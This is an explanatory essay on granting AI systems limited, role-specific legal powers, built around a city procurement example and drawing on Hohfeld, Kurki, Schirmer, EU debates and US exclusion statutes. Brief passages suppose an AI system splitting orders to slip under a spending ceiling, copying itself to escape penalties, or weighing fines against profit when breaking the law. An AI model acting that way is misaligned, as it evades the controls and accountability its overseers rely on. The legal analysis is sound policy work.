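# Limited, Role-Specific Legal Standing for AI Systems in Institutions

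## What it means to give an AI system a limited role

Limited, role-specific legal standing for AI systems is the idea that an institution can decide, one role at a time, what an AI system may legally do. For example, the system might supply a record to a court or sign orders up to a fixed sum without anyone first deciding whether it is a legal person.

Suppose a city purchasing office wants an AI system to compare suppliers' bids, place orders with the winners, and explain its choices if a supplier disputes one. The system ranks a local furniture maker second for a school chair contract, then orders 4,000 chairs from the winner when the schools needed 400. The furniture maker sues over the ranking, and the winner wants payment for all 4,000 chairs. This case raises four questions. May the court use the system's record of the comparison as evidence? May the system sign an order? If it does,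 does the order bind the city, the software company, the official who switched the system on, or nobody? And may the system decide who wins a tender, or only advise a person who decides?

The city could answer yes to the question about evidence and no to the one about tenders without contradicting itself. A till receipt is good evidence in many disputes, but that doesn't give the till authority to award a contract.

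Albania's government is building something close to this. In November 2026 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a centralised procurement system that relies on an AI system named Diella. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account of the event, Diella will oversee drafting technical specifications, calculating spending limits and evaluating bids, while people will still make the decisions. The Albanian press calls Diella a "virtual minister", as in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. That label doesn't settle any of the four questions, and whether Diella can sign anything depends on the rules about signing.

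### The legal vocabulary

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies. When a bakery trades as a company, the company rather than its founder owns the ovens and owes the rent.

A legal agent acts for someone else, called the principal, and can change the principal's legal position. When a city's buyer orders paper from a stationer, the city owes the price. The buyer's power to bind the city is called authority. It is actual authority if the city gave it to the buyer, and apparent authority if the city's conduct led the stationer to believe the buyer had it.

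A fiduciary has to act loyally and carefully in another's interest. An aunt who holds a child's inheritance as trustee may not lend it to her own failing shop, even if she is sure the shop will recover.

Delegation means passing a decision to someone else while keeping some responsibility for it. A head of purchasing who lets a deputy choose suppliers for small contracts still answers to the council when the deputy chooses badly. Attribution is the rule that treats an act, or a state of knowledge, as belonging to a particular person. If the bakery's driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, most legal systems treat the careless driving as the bakery's for the purpose of compensation. If a clerk opens a letter warning of contaminated flour, the law may treat the bakery as knowing about the flour even though no director saw the letter.

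The word "agent" has different meanings in software and in law. In software, an AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human direction. This describes the program's behaviour, not its legal status, so a city that buys a product called a "purchasing agent" has not appointed a legal agent. The word is used loosely for people too. An estate agent, for example, usually has no power to sell the house. Nor does legal agency require much independence, since someone who holds a power of attorney to sign a single deed is a legal agent with almost nothing to decide.

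### Status already comes in parts

The law has never granted these powers as a single set. In its 2019 report *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, the New Technologies Formation, a group of experts advising the European Commission, observed that legal personality "comes in many forms". Companies can sue, make contracts, take on debt, own property and commit crimes, but they cannot marry or vote in a general election. A child can own a house but in most countries cannot sell it alone, and an adult has to conduct the child's lawsuits. A court can also limit guardianship to certain decisions. It may take away an old man's power to manage his investments but leave him free to buy his groceries and choose where he lives.

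German law calls this *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. Schirmer's *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a company that has not yet completed its registration. The company can already buy supplies and hire staff, because it needs both to get started, but it has no capacity for anything that requires registration.

Role-specific standing applies the same approach to an AI system by giving it a set of incidents (the separate rights, powers, duties and liabilities that make up a legal status) for one role only, with stated limits. The purchasing system's only power might be to place orders below a certain sum. Some incidents are of little use alone, however. The New Technologies Formation pointed out that a legal personality could in theory consist solely of obligations, but that a defendant without assets cannot pay damages.

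### How the all-or-nothing question took over

Public debate has mostly focused on personhood as a whole rather than its parts, largely because of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). This resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose new rules. Members of the Parliament were worried about compensation for people harmed by robots. Existing liability rules worked when a victim could trace the harm to a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. The members reasoned that victims would be able to do this less often as robots became more autonomous.

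The European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine six possible solutions. Five dealt with compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who paid into the funds, and a register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth was to give robots a legal status of their own eventually. Under this option, the most advanced autonomous robots, if not others, could become "electronic persons" that had to compensate people for any damage they caused.

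The resolution was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Members also declared that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot", and they described robot autonomy as purely technological. Their list of a smart robot's characteristics included at least a minor physical support, so the purchasing system, which is only software, might not have qualified. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who wrote the underlying report, compared the proposed status to that of companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You’re Sorry*. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) adds that Delvaux wanted to open a discussion about liability and was not presenting electronic personhood as the best solution.

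Opponents answered in April 2018 with an open letter to the Commission, calling the new status "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported more than 150 signatories from robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics, and the Utrecht University blog RENFORCE (2018) reported 257 by 8 June.

The signatories made two arguments in the letter, which appears in translation in UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*. First, they thought Parliament overestimated what robots could do when it assumed that nobody could prove who was liable for a self-learning robot's damage. Second, they objected to each available legal model. If legislators modelled a robot's status on a human being's, the robot would acquire human rights, including dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with people's rights. They argued that the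 company model fails because a company has humans who represent and direct it, and a robot does not. A trust would still ultimately need a human trustee.

The factual argument was about the robots of 2018, and it weakens as systems improve. The argument from models does not depend on capability, but it applies only to a status copied from an existing model, a limit that RENFORCE noted at the time. A limited role does not have to copy any model in full. For example, a purchasing system with the power to place small orders gains no claim to wages or citizenship, and people direct it.

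The Commission's own experts opposed electronic personhood in 2019, for a different reason. They wrote that harm from even fully autonomous technology generally results from risks that existing persons created, and that where it does not, new laws aimed at those persons work better than a new kind of person. They gave the example of a driverless car that is liable for its own accidents. Someone would have to pay the car's insurance premiums or give it assets. If the money ran out, the victims would seek compensation from whoever benefited from the car. Victims would end up pursuing the same people less directly, after the new status had limited what they could collect.

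The European Parliament came to share this view in its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Members found it "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", since harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Later EU proposals left out electronic personhood. Legislators turned instead to the AI Act, which imposes safety obligations before harm occurs, and the Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

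The 2019 experts advised against electronic personhood, but the claim that they proposed it still circulates. It appears in the key findings of the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study by Andrea Bertolini.

Their conclusion was also narrower than either side tends to remember. They wrote that legal personality was unnecessary "for the purposes of liability", and that there was currently no need for it. That is a good reason not to make the purchasing system pay for the surplus chairs, but it leaves open whether the system may sign the order or whether a court may consider its record.

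### Three positions

Some people oppose giving AI systems any status at all. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, mainly argues that people mistake unpredictable output for a will. It borrows a line from the philosopher Mary Midgley that nobody can treat the same thing as both a tool and a colleague. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes the newest and broadest case, arguing that personhood for frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". Hoel and Aguirre think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness to ground personhood, partly because these systems run as swarms. The position also has support among legislators. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports on a bill planned by state representative Adrielle Camuel,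 which would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability. An exclusion statute is a law that declares AI systems incapable of being legal persons or of holding certain positions.

Others would grant standing role by role. Schirmer shares much of the first camp's worry, and calls it the "humanization trap". On this account, once something is a person, it is presumed to hold the rights other persons hold, and lawmakers need a reason to deny it worker protection or constitutional rights. Under partial capacity, the system instead starts with no rights, and whoever wants to add one must show that the system's function requires it. Schirmer regards present systems as "sophisticated servants" and admits that partial capacity may not be the best solution, only one that buys time.

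Delaware is considering a 2026 draft bill that would give an AI agent more than a single role, but with some of the same caution. The bill would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. The company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, all within a supervised trial, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026). The company would be the legal person, not the AI agent. The state was still considering the proposal in November, when Quinn (2026) described it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

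Defenders of wider personhood appeal to consistency. The legal theorists Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that nothing in a legal system that recognizes companies and ships as persons rules out recognizing artificial agents too. They write that refusing personhood to a future autonomous system might be only a "chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures like us". Lawrence Solum, who asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee, expected judges and juries to resist an AI's claim to constitutional rights. He thought this resistance might weaken if people dealt every day with AI systems that had humanlike intentionality. These arguments show that legislators could make AI systems legal persons, but not that they should. The 2019 experts' driverless car is a fair example of a legal status that is possible but does no good.

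Much of the disagreement between the first two camps is about whether limited standing will stay limited. Hoel and Aguirre warn of a slippery slope, and the history of companies gives them some support, since American companies once held narrow charters and now have free-speech rights. Schirmer's reversed burden addresses this concern only as long as courts and legislators keep applying it. Midgley's line is less of an obstacle to limited standing, since companies can sign contracts even though shareholders use them purely as instruments.

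### Useful standing and moral status

Two different reasons for granting standing underlie these disputes. A company has standing because it is useful for people to be able to trade with one entity instead of with 300 shareholders. If the company stops being useful, its owners can wind it up without wronging it. A child has standing because the child is owed it. A court may limit what a child can do alone, but no one may abolish the child's rights because they have become inconvenient.

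Deciding whether standing would be useful also takes different evidence from deciding whether it is owed. The purchasing office can judge usefulness by checking how reliable its records are, whether suppliers can tell what they are dealing with, and who can pay when an order goes wrong. Whether the system is owed standing depends on whether it is conscious or has interests that others can harm, and the office's files contain no evidence of either. Hoel and Aguirre keep the two questions separate by distinguishing "natural personhood" from the "juristic" kind that companies have, and they oppose both for AI systems.

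An office that gives an AI system a limited role has to decide only what standing is useful for that role. It can let the system place orders for a year and then withdraw that permission without committing to a view about the system's inner life. If AI systems turned out to have moral status, they might have claims against the office whether or not it had ever let one sign an order.

### The order of the work

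The office should take the steps in order, because an early answer can make later work unnecessary. If a statute reserves tender awards to a human official, the office doesn't need to work out how freely the system may award them.

1. Split the status that the system would need into separate rights, powers, duties and liabilities.
2. Check what the law forbids, exclusion statutes included.
3. Settle the terms of each role. For the purchasing office these are supplying evidence, signing orders, binding the city and choosing the winner of a tender; another institution might be considering a post of trust.
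4. Set the discretion, meaning the range of choices the system may make without asking anyone.
5. Decide who pays when the system causes harm, and do so before it starts work.
6. Review the role at fixed intervals, and withdraw it if necessary.

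## Splitting legal status into separate powers, duties and liabilities

The purchasing office lists every task in the role, works out which legal incident each task needs, and grants only those incidents. The system needs permission to read confidential documents so that it can compare bids, and the power to make the city owe money so that it can place orders. Neither task requires it to own a bank account, sue anyone or be protected from deletion, so the office withholds all three.

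The entries have to be precise, because "The system has the right to order chairs" could mean that the office breaks no rule by letting it order, that its order binds the city, or that the supplier has to deliver. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished these meanings in articles published in 1913 and 1917, and legal philosophers still use his terms.

### Hohfeld's scheme

Hohfeld treated every legal position as one end of a relationship between two parties, so if one party has a right, the other has a duty. Once a supplier has delivered 400 chairs, it has a right to the price and the city has a duty to pay. A power is the ability to change someone's legal position, such as the buyer's authority to bind the city. Hohfeld called the city's end of that relationship a liability, meaning that the city's legal position can be changed.

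When people say that a company is liable for an accident, they mean that it has to pay, which Hohfeld would call a duty rather than a liability. The office needs to track both the city's exposure (Hohfeld's "liability"), which begins when the system gets the power to order, and the city's duty to pay, which begins when the system uses that power.

The scheme has two more pairs. A permission, which Hohfeld called a privilege, means the other party has no right to object to your act. An immunity means the other party lacks the power to change your legal position. If nobody could withdraw the system's power to order, the system would have an immunity.

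Rights and powers often belong to different parties. The city's buyer has the power to order 400 chairs but no right to any of them. A purchasing system can be in the same position, changing what the city owes while owning nothing and being owed nothing. The scheme also helps the office check its list. Every incident involves a second party, so an entry that doesn't name that party is incomplete.

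### The "operator" of a driverless car

Traffic law was written for a human driver who holds a licence, obeys the signals and pays the fines. When driverless cars arrived, American legislators had to decide how to assign each of these powers, duties and liabilities, and they reached different answers.

In 2019, Florida's legislature provided that an automated driving system, when engaged, "shall be deemed to be the operator" of the vehicle under the state's traffic code, unless the context requires otherwise. Texas's 2017 statute instead makes the owner of the driving system the operator, "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and vehicle laws, whether or not the owner is in the car. The same section treats the system itself as licensed to drive.

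Texas therefore gave the system the licence but made the owner responsible when it runs a red light, whereas a human driver holds both the licence and the responsibility. The word "solely" also means that calling the owner the operator doesn't settle who compensates an injured cyclist. Florida's provision names an operator that has no money for a fine, so anyone enforcing the rule has to look elsewhere in the law for a person who can pay. Neither provision makes the car a legal person. For an office writing its own list, the Texas wording is the better model because it names a responsible person and states the purpose for which that person is responsible.

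### Kurki's bundle theory

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2019) thinks the usual definition of a legal person, as something with the capacity for rights and duties, fails in ordinary cases. Kurki calls this definition the Orthodox View. Suppose legislators come to believe household robots feel pain and pass a Robot Welfare Act against cruelty to them. If the robots do matter morally, the Act gives them rights, just as cruelty laws give animals rights. But lawyers don't classify a cat as a person, and a robot with the same protection wouldn't be one either. Kurki thinks a robot probably would be a person if nobody could own it any longer and the law treated an attempt to shut it down as attempted homicide.

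Under Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, legal personhood is a cluster of incidents, none of which is necessary or sufficient alone. Some are passive, such as protection from violence, and others are active, such as making contracts or being held responsible for a crime. Adults of sound mind have both kinds. Infants need other people to administer their rights and aren't held responsible for what they do, as Kurki notes in *Legal Personhood* (2023). An AI system that doesn't matter morally for its own sake could be a legal person only through the active incidents.

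Writers often offer three ways to classify an AI system used in commerce: as a tool, a representative or a legal person. The choice matters if, for example, a programming error makes the system leave an important clause out of a contract. If the system is a tool, the contract most likely stands, and the owner can try suing the programmer. If it is a representative, the contract may fail because the system exceeded its authority.

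Kurki finds these three choices too few because they combine two separate questions: how separate the system's assets and debts are from its owner's, and how far the system can act in law without supervision. A teenager's savings are separate from her father's, since his creditors can't take them, but he still has some control over how she spends them. An investment bank's trading software has a great deal of practical freedom, because it trades too fast for anyone to approve each deal, but it has neither kind of legal independence. It has no funds of its own, and the law treats every trade as the bank's act.

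The purchasing system could start in the same position. If the city wanted the option to disown orders above a ceiling, it would have to treat the system more like a representative, but the system would still need no money of its own.

Kurki thinks separation amounts to legal personhood when nobody can undo it. Roman slave owners could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The slave could make contracts, the owner's liability to the slave's creditors was limited to the value of the fund, and the owner could take the fund back at will. Kurki likewise sees a subsidiary run by an AI system as an extension of the parent company, which can close it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described how the founder of an American limited liability company could give up this control by handing the company to software and then withdrawing, leaving it with no members. Kurki doesn't vouch for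 the legal argument but accepts that, if it worked, the AI system would be a legal person. The office's ability to withdraw the role is therefore both a safety measure and part of what keeps the system from becoming a legal person.

Fasel, in *Shaving Ockham*, considers much of the theory's complexity unnecessary. Drawing on writers about animal rights, Fasel proposes that a legal person is a holder of fundamental rights, such as the right to bodily integrity, which other people's interests cannot easily override. Under this test, an animal with only a few weak protections is not a person. The test makes it easier to decide who counts as a person, but it doesn't help an office decide what its AI system may do, because a system with no fundamental rights could still have any mixture of powers.

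### Schirmer's rule for choosing incidents

Kurki sets out the incidents a legal status can contain but leaves open which ones should be granted. Under Schirmer's partial legal capacity, a system gets the incidents that its function requires. For example, a trading algorithm trades on its deployer's account, so it may need a capacity to help form contracts for the deployer. Schirmer expects this approach to be useful in contract law and even in criminal law.

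The German precedents fit AI systems less well than the rule does. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, observes that an unborn child and an unregistered company are both entities in the making, with a partial status that lasts until they get a full one. A purchasing system is not developing into an entity with full status. The homeowners' association, another German example, is a closer match because its limited capacity is not a transitional stage.

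A more practical difficulty is defining the system's function precisely. Mocanu points out that founders usually word a company's purpose so broadly that nobody can show the company has exceeded it. "Supports municipal procurement" would be too broad in the same way, while "orders school furniture from approved suppliers, up to 25,000 euros an order" would give a court specific limits to check. Mocanu suggests keeping registries of what AI systems are for and which capacities they need.

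Jurists in the 1930s defined partial legal capacity as the status of someone who has only the capacities that specific rules grant, and the German state used a distorted version of the concept to disenfranchise Jews. It is reasonable to give purchased software only the capacities its job requires, but treating anyone who is owed rights this way would take those rights away.

### Two meanings of "graded"

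People who reject the all-or-nothing question often say that legal status is graded. They may mean that it runs on a scale from less to more, or that it is a set of separate incidents, such as particular powers and duties, that can be granted individually. Kurki's chapter *Why Things Can Hold Rights* describes legal personality both as a matter of degree and as the possession of incidents.

Splitting legal status into separate incidents (powers, duties and liabilities) differs from placing it on a scale, because one selection of incidents ranks above another only if it contains everything in the other. A system that may order paper and furniture has more power than one that may order only paper, but a system that may only order paper can't be ranked against one that may only rank bids. If an office can grant or withhold ten incidents independently, it has 1,024 possible selections, while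 a scale that adds the same ten one at a time in a fixed order includes only 11 of them.

Mocanu prefers the word "gradient" to "bundle", because if removing one incident never turns a bundle into something else, the boundary of personhood looks arbitrary. On Mocanu's account, a gradient also reflects the kind of incident added or removed, so an entity can be a person for some purposes only. Mocanu compares this to the way screens mix colours from red, green and blue. The comparison fits a selection of separate incidents better than a single scale of personhood, since a colour depends on three separate amounts and orange is not more of a colour than violet. In practice, the gradient is close to Kurki's bundle, with more attention to what each incident is for. Mocanu presents the idea as a sketch that needs further research.

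The law professor Nadia Banteka, whose name also appears as "Batenka", does propose a true scale, but it runs in the opposite direction to the usual one, on which a system gains rights and duties as it becomes more autonomous. Banteka would narrow the bundle as the system becomes more autonomous, aware or intentional, because a legal person can shield the people behind it from liability, as a company shields its shareholders. If autonomy brought personhood, developers could protect themselves by releasing the systems they were least able to control. The forum essay *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* sets out the proposal with extracts.

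The essay illustrates this with a chatbot that tells a user how to bring down the local power grid and an autonomous system that brings it down unprompted. Under the usual scale, the developer is liable for the chatbot but not for the autonomous system. Banteka's scale reverses these outcomes, which gives the developer a strong reason to test the autonomous system before release.

Banteka's point about incentives is good, but it counts against only one incident, the liability shield. An office that chooses incidents separately can give a system the power to order while everyone behind it stays fully liable. The office can then judge the system's other powers on their merits. The inverted scale also gives no answer when the developer is bankrupt, when nobody knows who built the system, or when another AI system built it, as the essay points out.

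### The Chartered Autonomous Entity

The political economist Elinor Ostrom and Edella Schlager showed that rights over land can be held separately, so that someone may be entitled to use a field but not to sell it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw on this work to treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer to solve practical problems. They ask which obligations it would be useful to attach to an AI system in a given context, leaving aside what the system really is.

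Leibo and colleagues also require the bundle to be "addressable", meaning that people can identify the system, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. This is harder with software than with people, because a system facing a penalty might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes an indebted company and opens another. Leibo and colleagues therefore discuss registration, permanent identifiers and money that a system forfeits if it misbehaves.

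One proposed status for an autonomous agent that pursues a goal is the Chartered Autonomous Entity. It would have rights to perpetuity, property and contract, and duties of adherence to its mandate, transparency, systemic non-harm and self-maintenance. A Flexible Autonomous Entity would have the same rights and duties, except the duty to follow a mandate. A temporary version of either would lose the right to perpetuity and gain a duty to delete itself under specified conditions.

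The paper's main concern is a system without an owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running years after its owner's death. If it does harm, there may be nobody else to sue, so it makes some sense for the system to hold property. The city's system has an owner that has a budget and can easily be found. Perpetuity would make the system harder to retire, and property would only add a second debtor with less money than the city. This bundle is therefore wrong for the purchasing role by the paper's own standard of usefulness, although the duties of transparency and adherence to a mandate would suit the role well. Delaware's proposed AIC would give comparable rights to a company instead of the AI agent.

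### Duties without rights

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose a much smaller bundle in *Law-Following AI* (2025). The law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and developers would design agents to refuse to break the law for their principals. This is coherent under Hohfeld's scheme because the counterpart of an agent's duty is a right that someone else holds. If the purchasing system has a duty to reject late bids, the bidders who met the deadline hold the matching right, and the system needs no rights of its own.

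It is less clear what should happen when the system breaks its duty. Kurki had already considered duties that carry no penalty, which programmers would have to build into their systems so that the systems always obeyed. A programmer might refuse, and build a system that weighs the likely fine against the profit. A system might also misread the law. And some breaches do no harm. Kurki imagines a hotel that moves a family of four across the road at a 30 per cent discount so that a party of twelve can book the whole building. Everyone is better off, though the hotel has broken a contract. This last objection does little to weaken O'Keefe and colleagues' argument, which is mainly about serious matters such as criminal and constitutional law.

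Even an AI system that owns nothing can be penalized. Kurki suggests disabling it, which would deter any system that has to keep running to reach its goals. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, cited by Leibo and colleagues, think AI systems should have property rights so that they have something to lose. The purchasing office doesn't have to decide how to penalize its system. It can treat the duty as a design requirement and hold the city responsible to the bidders when the system fails to meet it.

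### The purchasing office's list

The table sets out a first version of the list. The legal check in the next step may remove some of the grants.

| Incident | Granted to the system? | Who carries the matching liability |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to read and rank bids | Yes | The city, if the system leaks a bid or ranks unfairly |
| Duty to record every comparison and order | Yes, as a design requirement | The city, if the record is missing or wrong |
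| Status of a witness in court | No | The official who vouches for the record |
| Power to order from approved suppliers, up to 25,000 euros an order | Yes | The city, which owes the price |
| Power to place larger orders | No | The city, once an official has approved the order |
| Power to award a tender | No | The city, through the official who decides |
| Power to raise its own ceiling or pass its powers to other software | No | The head of purchasing, who sets the limits |
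| Right to own money or property | No | The city, which keeps the budget and the debts |
| Capacity to sue and be sued | No | The city, which brings and defends claims |
| Duty to pay compensation | No | The city, which may have a claim against the software company |
| Immunity from losing the role | No | Nobody, since the office can end the role |

Suppose a school chair costs 50 euros. The 400 chairs the schools needed would cost 20,000 euros, which is under the ceiling, but the 4,000 the system ordered would cost 200,000, which is far above it. The software can enforce the ceiling by refusing to send such an order. If the order goes out anyway, the supplier may still be able to claim payment despite the ceiling, by relying on apparent authority.

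The system could also get around the ceiling by splitting its purchases. If it bought the 4,000 chairs in eight orders of 500, each order would cost 25,000 euros and stay within the limit. The office should therefore cap the monthly total as well.

### Powers without assets

An AI system that cannot pay for misusing a power can still reasonably be given one, because the power changes someone else's legal position, and that other party is the one that needs the money. For example, a junior clerk may be able to commit a city to a purchase worth ten times the clerk's salary. The supplier doesn't ask about the clerk's savings, because the city is the one that has to pay.

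The objection is sound when the duty to pay falls on the system itself. The office could also easily overlook what happens to a supplier when a system exceeds its authority. If a human representative does so and the principal escapes the contract, the supplier may be able to claim against the representative personally, but a claim against a system with no assets is worthless. Limiting the system's authority may therefore give the city a defence while leaving the supplier with nobody to claim against, unless the office names someone to cover the loss.

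Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", meaning capital or insurance registered for the system. The Roman peculium also capped what the owner owed. If a fund of 25,000 euros capped the city's debt on the 200,000-euro order in the same way, the supplier would be 175,000 euros short. The fund would protect suppliers if it were added to the city's liability, but using it to replace that liability would protect the city at their expense.

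### Incidents that come in clusters

The office cannot choose each legal incident independently of the others. Some are inseparable by definition, since a system cannot have the power to bind the city unless the city can be bound by what it does. Others depend on each other in practice. A duty to pay compensation requires property to pay it from, and someone must be able to go to court over that property. A spending ceiling is of little use without a record that shows when the system exceeded it. Threatening to disable a system has no effect if the system has a legal immunity from being switched off.

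These clusters are real but much smaller than full personhood. Different parties can often hold the pieces, as with the licence and the responsibility for traffic offences in the Texas statute. Before granting an incident, the office should ask what else the incident requires and whether a person can supply it. For small orders, the city can supply everything else. Ownership is different, because a system that held property in its own name would soon need several further incidents, so the slippery-slope worry is stronger there.

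### Whether the system itself can hold anything

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that there is no coherent status between person and object. They distinguish fictional persons created by law, such as companies, from human beings, whose personhood the law only recognises. The United Nations calls this recognition legal identity, and it brings fundamental rights such as freedom from slavery. They compare leaving AI systems as objects, making them fictional persons and granting them legal identity, and judge each option by whether it would keep the law free of contradictions. They conclude that the AI systems of 2025 should remain objects, and tentatively suggest that legal identity may be best for some future systems that closely resemble people.

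They find company-style personhood a poor fit for AI systems because of what they call the non-identity problem. A company is a way of organising people, whereas an AI system is a physical thing that runs on servers. A man can run his art supply business through a company, but he cannot become the company. Likewise, setting up a company for an AI system would leave the system an object, with no right to control the company.

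Alexander and colleagues object to hybrid forms of legal status. They accept that a limited legal person could hold assets and insurance for an AI system, but not that the system itself could hold limited rights and duties. They argue that one must already be a person to take on a role such as judge or knight, and that an authority cannot confer personhood the way it confers a knighthood. When the law does create a person by declaration, it appoints people to act on that person's behalf.

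Alexander and colleagues therefore read some well-known precedents differently from Leibo and colleagues, who cite ships that courts can arrest and New Zealand's Whanganui River as examples of legal persons created for a practical purpose. Alexander and colleagues think a lawsuit against a thing only lets a court reach owners who are absent or unknown. The wine in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) had no legal standing. They see a river with legal personality as an organisation of people with duties concerning the river.

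They are right about who must ultimately hold the rights and duties, and in the purchasing office's table that is the city or an official for every grant. Their argument does not rule out a power to place orders, because that power needs only a rule that the system's output changes what the city owes. Bayern points out that a contract can make an obligation depend on a dog's behaviour or the day's temperature without making the dog a legal person. The drawback of this answer is that the system's "standing" becomes shorthand for rules about the city, its officials and its suppliers.

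One of Kurki's examples suggests attaching that shorthand to a post rather than to a particular piece of software. Kurki imagines a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. An AI system runs it, and the foundation's rules require a new system every five years. Each system can hold claims only as the foundation's administrator, and a retired system keeps none. If the purchasing office attached its list to a post in the same way, a new version of the system would have no power to order anything until the office appointed it.

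## Checking what the law forbids, and the case for refusing any status

Before the office appoints the system to a role, it has to find out whether the law bars AI systems from that role. Some laws declare that an AI system isn't a person, which matters only if the role requires a person. Others reserve a post or a decision for human beings, which excludes the system whatever its status. Laws of the second kind are easier to miss because they often appear in older rules about company directors, trustees or public tenders that don't mention AI.

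The city in the example pays in euros, so American statutes do not bind it. But American states have written some of the most explicit bans, and offices elsewhere can learn from them what to look for.

### The four enacted bans

Legislators in 12 American states have introduced exclusion bills since 2022, and four states have enacted them, according to Alexander and Caviola (2026), who oppose the bills.

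| State | In force | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 1 July 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | 12 April 2023 | The legal definition of "person" does not include AI |
| Utah | 1 May 2024 | Courts, legislatures and rule-making bodies may not grant legal personhood to AI or recognise it |
| Tennessee | 23 April 2026 | The legal definition of "person" does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or machines |

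AI was at first a side issue in laws denying personhood. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes the Idaho and Utah statutes as reactions to efforts to extend personhood to nature, animals and sentient AI. Utah's ban also covers plants, weather and astronomical objects. Tony Rost notes in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, that legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri have since copied Utah's list of 11 categories into their own bills.

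The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) passed by 50 votes to 17 in the House and 30 to 5 in the Senate. The resulting law, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), doesn't define personhood, so a court would have to decide whether granting a single power counts as granting personhood. It probably doesn't, since lawyers don't usually call something a person because it has one of a person's legal rights or powers. The law also protects companies and other entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. Delaware's proposed AIC would be too new for that protection, but a challenger would still have to show that a company managed by AI is itself "artificial intelligence".

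North Dakota's legislators changed only a definition, so the effect depends on the other laws that use the word "person". If a purchasing law required "a person" to certify the lowest bid, an AI system could not certify it. But if the law required only a written record of the bids, the system could produce one.

An earlier draft of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) went much further, denying AI personhood "or any right personhood entails". Personhood entails the rights to own property and make contracts, so the draft could have blocked an institution from granting an AI even one of them. Legislators dropped this wording, and the shorter version passed by votes of 85 to 5 and 47 to 0. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023) describes that version as a clarification.

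The Utah Code's chapter on legal personhood (2024) binds government bodies, including city councils, and defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another kind of person. In Hohfeld's terms, the power to place orders is neither a right nor an obligation, so a Utah council could probably grant it to an AI system. Placing a legal duty on the system itself would be more likely to break this law, which is another reason to treat the system's duties as design requirements.

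The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the Utah statute in court as vague and unconstitutional (*Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, 2025). The case was still pending when Rost wrote in 2026.

Tennessee enacted its bill in 2026. Alexander and Caviola counted it as law that year, while Rost listed it as pending. The bill's history, in FastDemocracy's *SB 837* (2025), shows that the Senate passed it on 6 April and the House two days later. It became Public Chapter 781, and the law firm Orrick gives 23 April as the date it took effect. FastDemocracy also records that the House replaced its own bill with the Senate's version before the final vote, so anyone following the House bill could easily have missed the enactment.

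The sponsors justified the bill in the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) by pointing to AI chief executives, chatbots standing for election, and the suicides of people who had become intensely attached to chatbots. The new definition addresses these worries poorly. It keeps a chatbot off the ballot only if election law requires a candidate to be a person, and it doesn't change how a chatbot talks to a teenager.

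### Ohio's House Bill 469

Representative Thaddeus Claggett's bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, begins by declaring every AI system "nonsentient" and denying it any form of legal personhood. The next clause would void any marriage between an AI system and a human being or another AI system.

Institutions would most notice the clause on posts, which would bar an AI system from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and would void any such appointment. It would apply even if everyone agreed that the system was only a tool. The purchasing system could probably still rank bids and place small orders, but it could not become head of purchasing. It is unclear whether "similar role" would cover cases in between, such as a system that divides a budget among departments.

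Under the property clause, an AI system could not own land, intellectual property, financial accounts or digital assets. Whatever it generated or managed would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". A software company might develop the purchasing system, the city might deploy it and a contractor might run it, but the bill doesn't rank their claims.

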